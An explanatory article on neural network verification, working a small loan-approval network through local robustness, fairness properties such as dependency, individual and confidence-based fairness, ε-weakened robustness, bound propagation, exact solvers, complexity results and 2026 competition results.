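# Verifying fairness and ε-weakened robustness of neural networks

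## Background: how a verifier proves that a network is robust

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained neural network will do. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or stops without an answer. Testing, which runs the network on many inputs and counts the mistakes, cannot replace a proof because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs.

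Much of the field grew up around local robustness, the property that a small change to an input should not change the network's decision. In an early test case, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had certified earlier versions partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters, which could not rule out a wrong instruction between the simulated points. Researchers have since used the same kind of verifier to check fairness, which compares the treatment of two people or two groups, and ε-weakened robustness, which allows a bounded share of inputs to fail.

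### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum, its pre-activation, through an activation function. Verification work usually uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A ReLU neuron with a positive pre-activation is active and passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. It is a linear function in either state, so if the state of every neuron were known, verification would require only linear programming, which computers do quickly.

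The last layer outputs scores called logits. If it outputs a single logit z, the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. If it outputs one logit z_i for each class i, softmax gives class i the probability e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability, the argmax.

The running example is a network that says yes or no to an applicant. Its inputs are a score x between 0 and 1 and a protected attribute s, such as sex, coded 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and one logit:

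h1 = ReLU(x − 0.1s)

h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

z = 4h1 − 2h2 − 1

The decision is yes when z is positive. Working through the neurons' states gives z as a chain of straight segments:

| | x from 0 to 0.1 | x from 0.1 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 4x − 1 | 4x − 1 | 2x |
| s = 1 | −1 | 4x − 1.4 | 2x − 0.4 |

An applicant with s = 0 needs a score above 0.25, and one with s = 1 needs a score above 0.35. Across all inputs, z ranges from −1 to 2.

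### Robustness as an optimisation problem

A network is locally robust at an input if it predicts the same class for every input within distance r. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), so the "ball" of radius r is a box. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that linear inequalities can describe this box but not a Euclidean ball, and that systems of linear constraints are generally much easier to solve than polynomial ones.

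Let c be the class the network predicts at the original input, and define the margin at any input as the logit z_c minus the largest other logit. The verifier minimises this margin over the ball. If the minimum is positive, the network predicts c everywhere in the ball, so it is robust there. If the minimum is negative, the minimising input is a counterexample.

With a single logit and a yes decision, the margin is z. An applicant with x = 0.40 and s = 0 has z = 0.6. If s stays fixed, raising x increases z, so the answer stays yes. Lowering x to 0.25 brings z to zero, and the answer becomes no. The robustness radius in x is therefore 0.15, and any smaller change in x leaves the answer at yes.

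Because the definition depends only on which class the network predicts, the verifier can drop the final sigmoid or softmax and work with the logits. The sigmoid is strictly increasing and equals one half at z = 0, so the probability is above one half exactly when the logit is positive. Softmax exponentiates each logit, which preserves their order, and divides by the same positive sum, so class i has a higher probability than class j exactly when z_i > z_j. Working with the logits also avoids having to evaluate these functions. Wurm notes that a computer cannot evaluate certain sigmoid-like functions exactly, and that with exponentials inside a network, even deciding which output is larger may be as hard as a logic problem that is not known to be decidable.

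This simplification does not work for properties that depend on the probabilities themselves. Changing s from 0 to 1 lowers the example's logit by 0.4 at both x = 0.40 and x = 0.90, but it lowers the probability of a yes by 0.096 at x = 0.40 and by only 0.056 at x = 0.90. A verifier that has to bound such differences must therefore account for the sigmoid curve that converts logits to probabilities.

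A robustness proof covers one input to one trained network, and a network's accuracy poorly predicts how many such proofs will succeed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a digit classifier that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy varied little across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of 100 test images that a leading verifier could certify at r = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

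### Bounding the output

Minimising the margin exactly is hard on a large network, so verifiers start with a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which takes less computation to find. Bound propagation computes such bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. Its simplest form replaces every number with an interval.

Over the example's whole input range, the pre-activation of h1 lies in [−0.1, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1]. The pre-activation of h2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so h2 lies in [0, 0.5]. Combining the smallest h1 with the largest h2 gives a lower bound on z of 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and the opposite combination gives an upper bound of 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. The interval [−2, 3] is valid but wider than the true range [−1, 2], because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. For the logit z to reach −2, x would have to be both near 0, to minimize h1, and equal to 1, to maximize h2.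 In a deep network, such errors compound from layer to layer.

The same slack appears in the robustness query at x = 0.40, s = 0. For r = 0.10, x stays at or below 0.5, h2 is 0 throughout, and z is at least 4 × 0.30 − 1 = 0.2, so interval bounds prove robustness. For r = 0.14, x runs from 0.26 to 0.54, h2 can reach 0.04, and the interval bound on z is 1.04 − 0.08 − 1 = −0.04. This bound is inconclusive because no actual input attains it, and the true minimum is 0.04. Interval bounds prove robustness for this applicant only up to a radius of about 0.133, although the network is robust almost to 0.15.

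Linear relaxation keeps some of the lost connection between neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron has pre-activation a between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, set out the three standard constraints on its output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l)

Linear relaxations enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle, the tightest enclosure that convex linear constraints allow. For r = 0.14 the pre-activation of h2 lies between −0.24 and 0.04, and the upper edge of the triangle becomes h2 ≤ (x − 0.26)/7, so h2 can be large only where x is large. Substituting this bound gives z ≥ 4x − 2(x − 0.26)/7 − 1, which is smallest at x = 0.26, where it equals 0.04. The relaxation therefore proves that z is positive, which the intervals could not. The relaxation is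 not always exact. Over the full range of x with s = 1, the true minimum of z is −1 but the triangle gives −1.1, because it allows h2 = 0.05 at x = 0.1, where the real h2 is 0.

A linear-programming solver can work with these triangles directly, but this is slow on big networks. A faster method bounds each neuron with one straight line above and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until the bound on the output is a linear function of the input. The lower line can be y ≥ αa for any slope α between 0 and 1, and the choice of slope affects how tight the output bound is. In the example with s = 0, the bound over the full range of x is z ≤ 3 − α, which gives a loose bound of 3 when α = 0 and the true maximum of 2 when α = 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International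 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Getting an exact answer

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into parts, a method called branch and bound. In the example with r = 0.14 and the crude intervals, it can split on the state of h2. If h2 is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and z is at least 4 × 0.26 − 1 = 0.04. If h2 is active, x lies between 0.5 and 0.54 and z is at least 2 − 0.08 − 1 = 0.92. Both bounds are positive, so the query is proved with the same arithmetic that failed on the undivided problem. With r = 0.16, the inactive branch gives a bound of −0.04, and an actual input attains it: x = 0.24, where the network's answer is no. On larger networks, the verifier keeps splitting the undecided parts by neuron state or by input range. Once it has fixed the state of every ReLU in a part, only a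 linear program is left to solve.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) hands the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. It represents the state of each uncertain neuron by a variable b that must be 0 or 1. In the encoding that Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe, h2 at r = 0.14 becomes:

x − 0.5 = h2 − t

0 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.04(1 − b)

0 ≤ t ≤ 0.24b

Setting b = 0 forces t to 0 and makes the neuron active, while setting b = 1 forces h2 to 0. The neuron h1 needs no such variable, since x never falls below 0.26. Minimising 4x − 2h2 − 1 gives 1 when b = 0 and 0.04 when b = 1, so the solver returns 0.04, the exact minimum. The constants 0.04 and 0.24 come from the limits on the pre-activation, which is why the encoding needs bounded inputs. With these constants, letting b take any value between 0 and 1 reduces the constraints to exactly the triangle above,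 which is the linear relaxation, so tighter bounds also speed up the exact search.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat verification as a logic problem. The user negates the property, and the solver looks for values that satisfy the negation, which in this example means an x between 0.26 and 0.54 with z ≤ 0. Such an x would be a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves robustness. The obvious encoding splits each ReLU into two cases, which can produce 2^n combinations for n neurons. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs, and gives each neuron one variable for its value before ReLU and one for its value after. These variables may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. Reluplex repairs the violations one at a time and, in the published experiments, split a neuron into its two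 cases only once it had needed five repairs.

Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, and in the running example this is enough to answer the query without splitting. If z ≤ 0, then 4x ≤ 1 + 2h2 ≤ 1.08, so x is at most 0.27. This makes x − 0.5 negative, so h2 must be 0. Then 4x ≤ 1, so x is at most 0.25, which contradicts the starting condition x ≥ 0.26 and proves that no counterexample exists. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed the state of all the others. They also tested several solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit on each. Reluplex solved all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none.

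### Soundness, completeness and the cost of both

A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is valid, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. With r = 0.14, for example, interval bounds produced no false result but could not settle the instance. For ReLU networks, branch and bound, MILP and Reluplex are both sound and complete in theory, but actual programs compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they still did not claim that their program was guaranteed to be sound.

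Complete verification is slow in the worst case because the underlying problem is NP-hard. Katz and colleagues published a proof of this that contained gaps. Sälzer and Lange repaired it and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. The proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not w", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − w)), which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The network adds up these values, so its output reaches the number of clauses only when all of them hold. A few more neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Any program that could always decide quickly whether the network reaches that output would solve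 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a program exists.

Verification is hard because the number of possible patterns of active and inactive neurons doubles with each added ReLU neuron. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, since a verifier could then try every pattern and solve one linear program for each. The running example has four patterns, while an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLU neurons, has about 10^90. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four.

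### The current tools

Nine years later those queries are routine. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, includes 186 of them with a time limit of about two minutes each, and in 2026 three tools settled them all. The same tools were the top three of 13 in the overall ranking. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points, and according to Le and Cao it had also won every edition from 2021 to 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, scored 2,279, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, scored 1,814. Ladner and colleagues credit the best results to linear bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

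| Benchmark | Parameters | Queries α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is evidently a bad predictor of difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves little to prove even for a large network. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain softmax in their inner layers, where a verifier cannot drop it, and the organisers of that benchmark had removed the queries that simple bounds could settle. The choice of queries can also make easily certified networks look hard. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 queries in a benchmark of classifiers trained to be easy to certify, but the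 benchmark's designer had picked many of those queries because they were slow or unsolved. The same tool had timed out on 5% of the 60,000 queries from which he drew them.

Soundness remains a practical worry. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they catch a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. By that test, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. That may be an advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every query with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. I would not rely much on ACT's result until another tool reproduces it.

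The tools are also moving beyond robustness. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) presents a general-purpose verifier that has exact and approximate modes, handles both sigmoid and ReLU, and now includes fairness checks. Comparing two people requires a property that applies the same network more than once, which the competition's old file format could not express. The 2026 competition introduced a format that can, and α,β-CROWN settled all 100 queries in the two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in that format.

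## Stating the property: fairness and weakened robustness as mathematical problems

Local robustness concerns one applicant at a time. When a lender asks whether its network treats men and women alike, the question covers everyone who might apply, and answering it means comparing two outputs of the same network. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of one program a hyperproperty. Fairness hyperproperties need careful wording because some of the obvious definitions are impossible for a useful network to satisfy and others are too easy to satisfy.

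### From one input to pairs of inputs

Dependency fairness is the simplest fairness property to write down. Split each input into the protected attribute s and everything else, x. The property holds if, for every x and every two values s and s′,

class(x, s) = class(x, s′)

The running example fails the fairness property. At x = 0.30 the logit is 0.2 with s = 0 and −0.2 with s = 1, so changing the protected attribute turns a yes into a no. The same happens at every score above 0.25 and up to 0.35. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, checking the property becomes the optimisation problem of finding the largest gap between the outputs for s = 0 and s = 1 over all x. The largest gap is 0 for a fair network and 1 for this one.

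Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a local robustness query has a reference point. The class of the fixed input is already known, so one run on a neighbour can expose a counterexample. Without a fixed input, a single output can't show a violation. For example, rejecting an applicant with score x = 0.30 is objectionable only if the network accepts another applicant with the same score. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) use the term 2-safety for properties that relate two runs in this way in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. Verifiers check these properties by joining two copies of the network into a product network.

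The fairness query also covers a larger domain than the robustness query. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, stress that both inputs vary over the whole input space, so approximations that hold only near one input are no use. In the robustness query at x = 0.40 with r = 0.14, only one neuron had an uncertain state. In the fairness query, x runs from 0 to 1, which leaves h2 uncertain in both copies and h1 uncertain in the copy with s = 1.

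Trained networks often fail checks for individual fairness. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a verification run that found violations in 19 networks, left six undecided and proved none fair.

Many researchers use "individual fairness" as another name for dependency fairness. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the typical formalisation as requiring that predictions stay the same when sensitive attributes change. The term also has an older, broader meaning, which covers people whose other attributes differ slightly and is harder to state.

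### Why plain global robustness fails

No useful classifier can satisfy plain global robustness, the natural extension of local robustness, which requires any two inputs within distance r to get the same class. With s = 0, the example network outputs yes at x = 1 and no at x = 0. If we lower the score x from 1 to 0 in steps no longer than r, some step must change the class, however small r is. For r = 0.01, the class changes between the scores 0.251 and 0.249. The same argument works on any input space without gaps, so plain global robustness forces a classifier on such a space to put every input in the same class.

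Wurm notes that a classifier can have two classes and still pass if a strip at least r wide separates them and the two outputs tie exactly throughout the strip, so that either class is acceptable there. This exception is artificial, since ordinary training does not produce such strips.

Dependency fairness avoids the problem because it compares people with identical scores, so it allows no small steps along x. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) gives each attribute its own threshold for how far two similar people may differ. Its definition reduces to dependency fairness when the protected attribute has no limit and every other threshold is zero. If a continuous attribute has a positive threshold, it is again impossible to require identical classes. If the example network ignored s and approved everyone above 0.25, two applicants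 of different sex with scores of 0.251 and 0.249 would still get different answers.

### Tolerating a small difference in output

One repair is to compare probabilities instead of classes. This idea comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which starts from the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. It assumes a similarity metric d, a function that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. For a yes/no decision, the probabilities of a yes for two people x and x′ must differ by at most d(x, x′).

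Benussi and colleagues, following John and colleagues, use a version with two fixed numbers. A network f is individually fair if

d(x, x′) ≤ η implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every pair of inputs, where f(x) is the probability of a yes. The verifier computes δ_max, the largest output gap over all pairs within distance η, and compares it with δ.

In the running example, let d measure the difference in score and ignore s. For η = 0, the worst pair is at x = 0.30, where the probabilities are 0.550 and 0.450, so δ_max is just under 0.1 and the network passes at δ = 0.1. For η = 0.05, the worst pair is a score of 0.325 with s = 0 and a score of 0.275 with s = 1. Their logits are 0.3 and −0.3, so δ_max rises to 0.149 and the network fails at δ = 0.1.

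Dwork and colleagues' condition is stricter for people who are very close. At distance zero it requires identical probabilities, so the example fails. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes this condition by adding a small constant τ to the permitted difference, and the example passes with τ = 0.1.

An output tolerance has a serious weakness when the lender must approve or reject each applicant. The two applicants at x = 0.30 pass the test at δ = 0.1 but receive opposite decisions, because the network approves only scores above one half. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by having the classifier draw its decision at random, so applicants with approval chances of 55% and 45% are treated similarly.

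### Excusing uncertain decisions

Athavale and colleagues keep the comparison of classes but exempt decisions the network is unsure about. They define confidence as the highest probability in the softmax output. Their property, confidence-based global fairness, holds if, for every pair of similar people with different protected attributes,

conf(f(x)) > κ implies class(x) = class(x′)

The verifier searches for a pair of inputs that the network puts in different classes, at least one of them with confidence above κ. In the running example, when both applicants have the same score, the most confident such pair is at x = 0.35. The applicant with s = 0 has a logit of 0.4 and gets a yes with confidence 0.599. The applicant with s = 1 has a logit of 0 and gets a no. The network therefore fails at κ = 0.55 and passes at κ = 0.60.

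With two classes, the verifier can check this property without the sigmoid by setting a threshold on the logit, because σ(z) > κ is equivalent to z > ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For κ = 0.60, the threshold is 0.405. With three or more classes, the confidence depends on all the logits, so the verifier has to keep the softmax.

The same threshold repairs global robustness. On a network trained on German credit data, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples for κ below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75, even when they allowed larger distances between the inputs. They also tested fairness on that network and on one trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants will reoffend:

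| Network | Protected attribute | κ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | gender | 0.5 | proved |
| German credit | age | 0.5 | proved |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.5 | counterexample |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved |

For gender, the COMPAS network had counterexamples at every confidence level tested. The proof for ethnicity at 0.999 may mean little, because it covers only people whom the network classifies with more than 99.9% confidence. The running example never exceeds a confidence of 0.881, so at κ = 0.9 it would pass even though the proof would cover no applicants. To interpret such a result, a reader also needs to know how many people reach the threshold.

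Boetius and Leue describe a related repair that adds an output class to the network meaning "not robust here". Pairs that include this class do not count as violations, so the class can fill the strip around the decision boundary.

### Permitting a share of failures

ε-weakened robustness replaces "for all" with a proportion. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for one input x and radius r:

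(volume of the inputs within r of x that get the right class) / (volume of all inputs within r of x) > 1 − ε

Equivalently, an input drawn uniformly from the ball gets the right class with probability above 1 − ε. If the inputs are discrete, a count of inputs replaces the volume.

If yes is the right answer for the applicant with x = 0.40 and s = 0, the network is locally robust around that applicant only for r below 0.15. At r = 0.20, the scores run from 0.20 to 0.60. Those above 0.25, which make up 87.5% of the range, get a yes, so the network is ε-weakened robust there for any ε above 0.125. Huang and colleagues also pose the reverse problem of finding the largest radius for a given ε. For ε = 0.2, the largest radius for this applicant is 0.25.

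Huang and colleagues argue that perfectly safe regions are too small to be informative. They cite a finding that more than 90% of the regions around images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, are unsafe for a well-trained network at a radius of 2/255, or two brightness levels per pixel. They also argue that in high dimensions, slightly underestimating the safe radius excludes most of the safe region. If the safe region around an image is a ball and the verifier certifies a ball with a radius 10% too small, then in 100 dimensions the certified ball contains 0.9^100 of the safe volume, or about 0.003%.

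Because the definition refers to the correct class instead of the predicted one, it also applies around a misclassified input, where it measures how much of the surrounding region is misclassified. It can also treat more than one class as correct. For example, a self-driving car that mistakes another car for a truck may still avoid it, so both labels can count as correct.

Keeping the share of failing inputs small offers little protection against an attacker, who will look for those inputs. Huang and colleagues intend weakened robustness for perturbations that are not deliberately crafted, such as a raindrop on a camera.

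Demanding ε-weakened robustness at every input would not rescue global robustness. For a score just above 0.25, almost half of any small ball lies on the "no" side, so the demand fails for every ε below one half. The share has to run over pairs drawn from the whole population. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, write individual fairness in this way:

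Pr[class(x) ≠ class(x′) given that x and x′ are similar] < ε

If x is uniform, s is fixed at 0 and the second score is uniform within 0.05 of the first, 2.5% of pairs fall on opposite sides of the boundary, so the example passes at ε = 0.05. If the two people instead have the same score but different values of s, 10% of pairs get different answers and the example fails.

### Comparing groups

Demographic parity does not compare individuals at all. It requires

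Pr[yes given the disadvantaged group] / Pr[yes given the advantaged group] ≥ γ

With x uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, the running example approves 75% of applicants with s = 0 and 65% of those with s = 1. The ratio is 0.87, so parity holds at γ = 0.8 and fails at γ = 0.9. These rates don't show that applicants with s = 1 and x between 0.25 and 0.35 are rejected but would be approved if s were 0. Dwork and colleagues note a worse case, in which a firm can satisfy parity by accepting equal shares of both groups while deliberately choosing the wrong members of one.

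In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) call 0.8 a common choice for γ. This matches the "four-fifths rule" in US federal hiring guidelines from 1978. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the same ones.

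To check the ratio, Boetius and colleagues break it into four probabilities. For each of the two groups, they use the probability that a person belongs to it and the probability that a person belongs to it and gets a yes. The verifier bounds each probability and combines the bounds. A failed check produces only numbers, not a pair of people as a counterexample. Albarghouthi and colleagues warn that it may be hard to explain to a user why a program accepts 40% of one group and 70% of another.

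### How hard each problem is

| Property | What it quantifies over | Network copies | Does sigmoid or softmax matter? | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | every input near a given one | 1 | no | co-NP-complete |
| Dependency fairness | every pair differing only in s | 2 | no | co-NP-complete |
| Individual fairness | every pair within η | 2 | yes | co-NP-complete if δ applies to logits |
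| Confidence-based global fairness | every similar pair with one confidence above κ | 2 | only with three or more classes | co-NP-complete with two classes |
| Demographic parity | share of each group | 1 | no | #P-hard for probability statements in general |
| ε-weakened robustness | share of one ball | 1 | no | PP-complete |

A property is in co-NP if every violation has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For a ReLU network, Wurm's certificate lists which neurons are active at the counterexample, which reduces the check to linear programming. Some sources, such as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), call robustness verification NP-complete, while others, such as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), call it co-NP-complete. "NP-complete" fits the question of whether a counterexample exists, and "co-NP-complete"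 fits the question of whether the property holds everywhere.

Wurm proves that local robustness and global robustness with an output tolerance are both co-NP-complete. Checking all pairs instead of one input therefore makes the searches much larger but does not change the complexity class. A short argument places dependency fairness in the same class. Suppose it is hard to tell whether the output of a network N ever exceeds 0. We can build a classifier that always answers no when s = 0, and that answers yes when s = 1 exactly if N exceeds 0. This classifier is fair only if N never exceeds 0, so a fast fairness check could be used to decide quickly whether N ever does. If the constant no has high confidence, the same construction covers the confidence-based property with two classes.

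Sigmoids make the theory much less certain. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact verification of networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons is equivalent to the open problem that Wurm raised. Alfred Tarski posed this problem in the 1950s, asking whether any algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. If the verifier may be wrong by a small margin, verification becomes NP-complete. These results cover networks with sigmoids in any layer. Verifying individual fairness for a ReLU network may be easier, because it needs only one sigmoid at the output of each copy.

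Although ε-weakened robustness is easier for a network to satisfy than local robustness, deciding it exactly is at least as hard in the worst case, because PP contains both NP and co-NP. One counterexample is enough to refute local robustness but not ε-weakened robustness, which requires measuring the region of inputs where the network fails.

### Withholding the protected attribute

Boetius and Leue consider dependency fairness "overly simplistic" because a developer can satisfy it by never giving the network the protected attribute s. If s is not an input, changing it cannot change the output, so the property holds trivially. Boetius and colleagues repeat the objection and add that withholding the attribute does not guarantee fairness and can even be harmful.

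The network can still discriminate through attributes that carry the same information as the protected one. Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings, and cite a study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual orientation of their male friends on Facebook. In a hiring example, Albarghouthi and colleagues describe a program that reads only an applicant's college rank and years of experience. In their model of the population, ethnic minority applicants attended colleges ranked five places lower on average. Under this model, the program hires about 19% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants.

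The same effect appears in the running example if we remove s, so that everyone needs a score above 0.25. Dependency fairness then holds. But if scores in the disadvantaged group are uniform between 0 and 0.5, perhaps because its members attended worse schools, the approval rates become 75% and 50%, and parity fails with a ratio of 0.67.

Individual fairness can catch this if the similarity metric accounts for correlated attributes. Benussi and colleagues give the protected attribute a weight of zero and adjust the other weights according to how strongly each attribute correlates with it. They also use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between attributes, and distances that a separate neural network computes. In the example, a metric could compare people by their rank within their own group. Scores of 0.40 in the advantaged group and 0.20 in the disadvantaged group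 are both at the 40th percentile, so the two people count as identical. The network gives them probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45, which violates individual fairness at δ = 0.1.

This reply works only if the metric is right. Comparing people by rank is reasonable if the lower scores reflect unequal schooling and do little to predict who will repay a loan, but if the scores predict repayment equally well in both groups, the metric equates people who differ. A verifier cannot determine which view is correct. Dwork and colleagues compare such adjustments to how some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

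### Who chooses the metric and the population

Dwork and colleagues wanted the similarity metric to come from outside the firm that uses the classifier. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. Later work on verification is less demanding about the source of the metric. John and colleagues set their thresholds from knowledge of the dataset, and Benussi and colleagues describe a metric supplied by a domain expert but learn the metrics they test from data.

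A metric is hardest to learn from data for comparisons across groups, where it matters most for fairness. Dwork and colleagues think machine learning can help to compare people within one group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight. They suggest asking an expert panel about selected pairs and filling in the rest. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* points out that relying on samples cannot guarantee metric fairness for every pair.

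A firm that picks its own definition of fairness has many ways to pass verification. The original running example fails dependency fairness, but it satisfies individual fairness at η = 0 and δ = 0.1, confidence-based fairness at κ = 0.6 and demographic parity at γ = 0.8. It would be safer to choose the property and its thresholds before running the verifier.

Parity also depends on the distribution of inputs. If all scores in both groups were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the running example would approve 75% of one group and 25% of the other, a ratio of one third. If all scores were above 0.5, it would approve everyone. Albarghouthi and colleagues propose that a government agency publish a model of the population, built for example from census data, and that firms verify their programs against it.

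*Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) measured how much this choice matters. It tests FairSquare, a verifier that the same group built, on 13 programs that predict income, with a required ratio of 0.85 between women and men. FairSquare proved 11 of the programs fair under a population model with independent attributes, but it proved six of those 11 unfair under a simple model with correlated attributes. Three of the six were decision trees that never read the applicant's sex.

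The independent model was a baseline that the researchers expected every program to pass, so we learn little about the programs from those 11 proofs. A census-based model would be more realistic, but the people who apply for a particular job or loan can differ from the general population. A parity proof may therefore need redoing when the applicants change, even if the network stays the same.

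## Proving that similar people get the same decision

Dependency fairness compares two runs of one network, but most verifiers accept one network, one set of inputs and one condition on the output. Researchers had already solved this problem for ordinary programs with self-composition, which runs two copies of a program side by side and treats the pair as a single program. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) applied this technique to neural networks. Its product network takes two people as one input, so a claim about every pair of people becomes a claim about every input.

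### Building the query

The product network reads both applicants' attributes as one longer list, (x, s, x′, s′). Each weight matrix W of the original network becomes a larger matrix with W twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros ensure that no neuron in one copy reads anything from the other. For the running example, this gives four hidden neurons and two logits:

h1 = ReLU(x − 0.1s), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), z = 4h1 − 2h2 − 1

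h1′ = ReLU(x′ − 0.1s′), h2′ = ReLU(x′ − 0.5), z′ = 4h1′ − 2h2′ − 1

Three further constraints turn this into a fairness query:

- The applicants have the same score: x = x′.
- They differ in the protected attribute: s = 0 and s′ = 1.
- They get different answers: either z > 0 and z′ < 0, or z < 0 and z′ > 0.

The solver looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints at once. Any it finds describe two people whom the network treats differently, and if it proves that none exist, the network is fair. In the example, the first alternative in the last constraint requires 4x − 1 > 0 and 4x − 1.4 < 0, so any score between 0.25 and 0.35 is a solution. The second alternative has no solution because changing s from 0 to 1 never raises the logit.

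The same construction works for looser definitions of similarity. When each attribute i has its own threshold η_i, Khedr and Shoukry replace the equality with |x_i − x_i′| ≤ η_i, which is still a linear constraint.

As in a local robustness query, the verifier can drop the sigmoid. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) shows formally that two people get different classes exactly when their logits have opposite signs. If a yes/no network instead has two logits and a softmax, the verifier checks whether the same logit is larger for both people. The rest of the query contains only linear operations and ReLUs, so a solver built for ReLU networks can answer it exactly.

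The second copy adds computation because doubling the number of neurons squares the number of possible activation patterns, from 4 to 16 in the example. But most of these patterns cannot occur once the copies share a score. As x rises from 0 to 1, h1 is active throughout, h1′ switches on at 0.1, and h2 and h2′ switch on together at 0.5, so only three patterns occur. Practical fairness verifiers depend on ruling out impossible patterns early.

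### Why the copies must share their inputs

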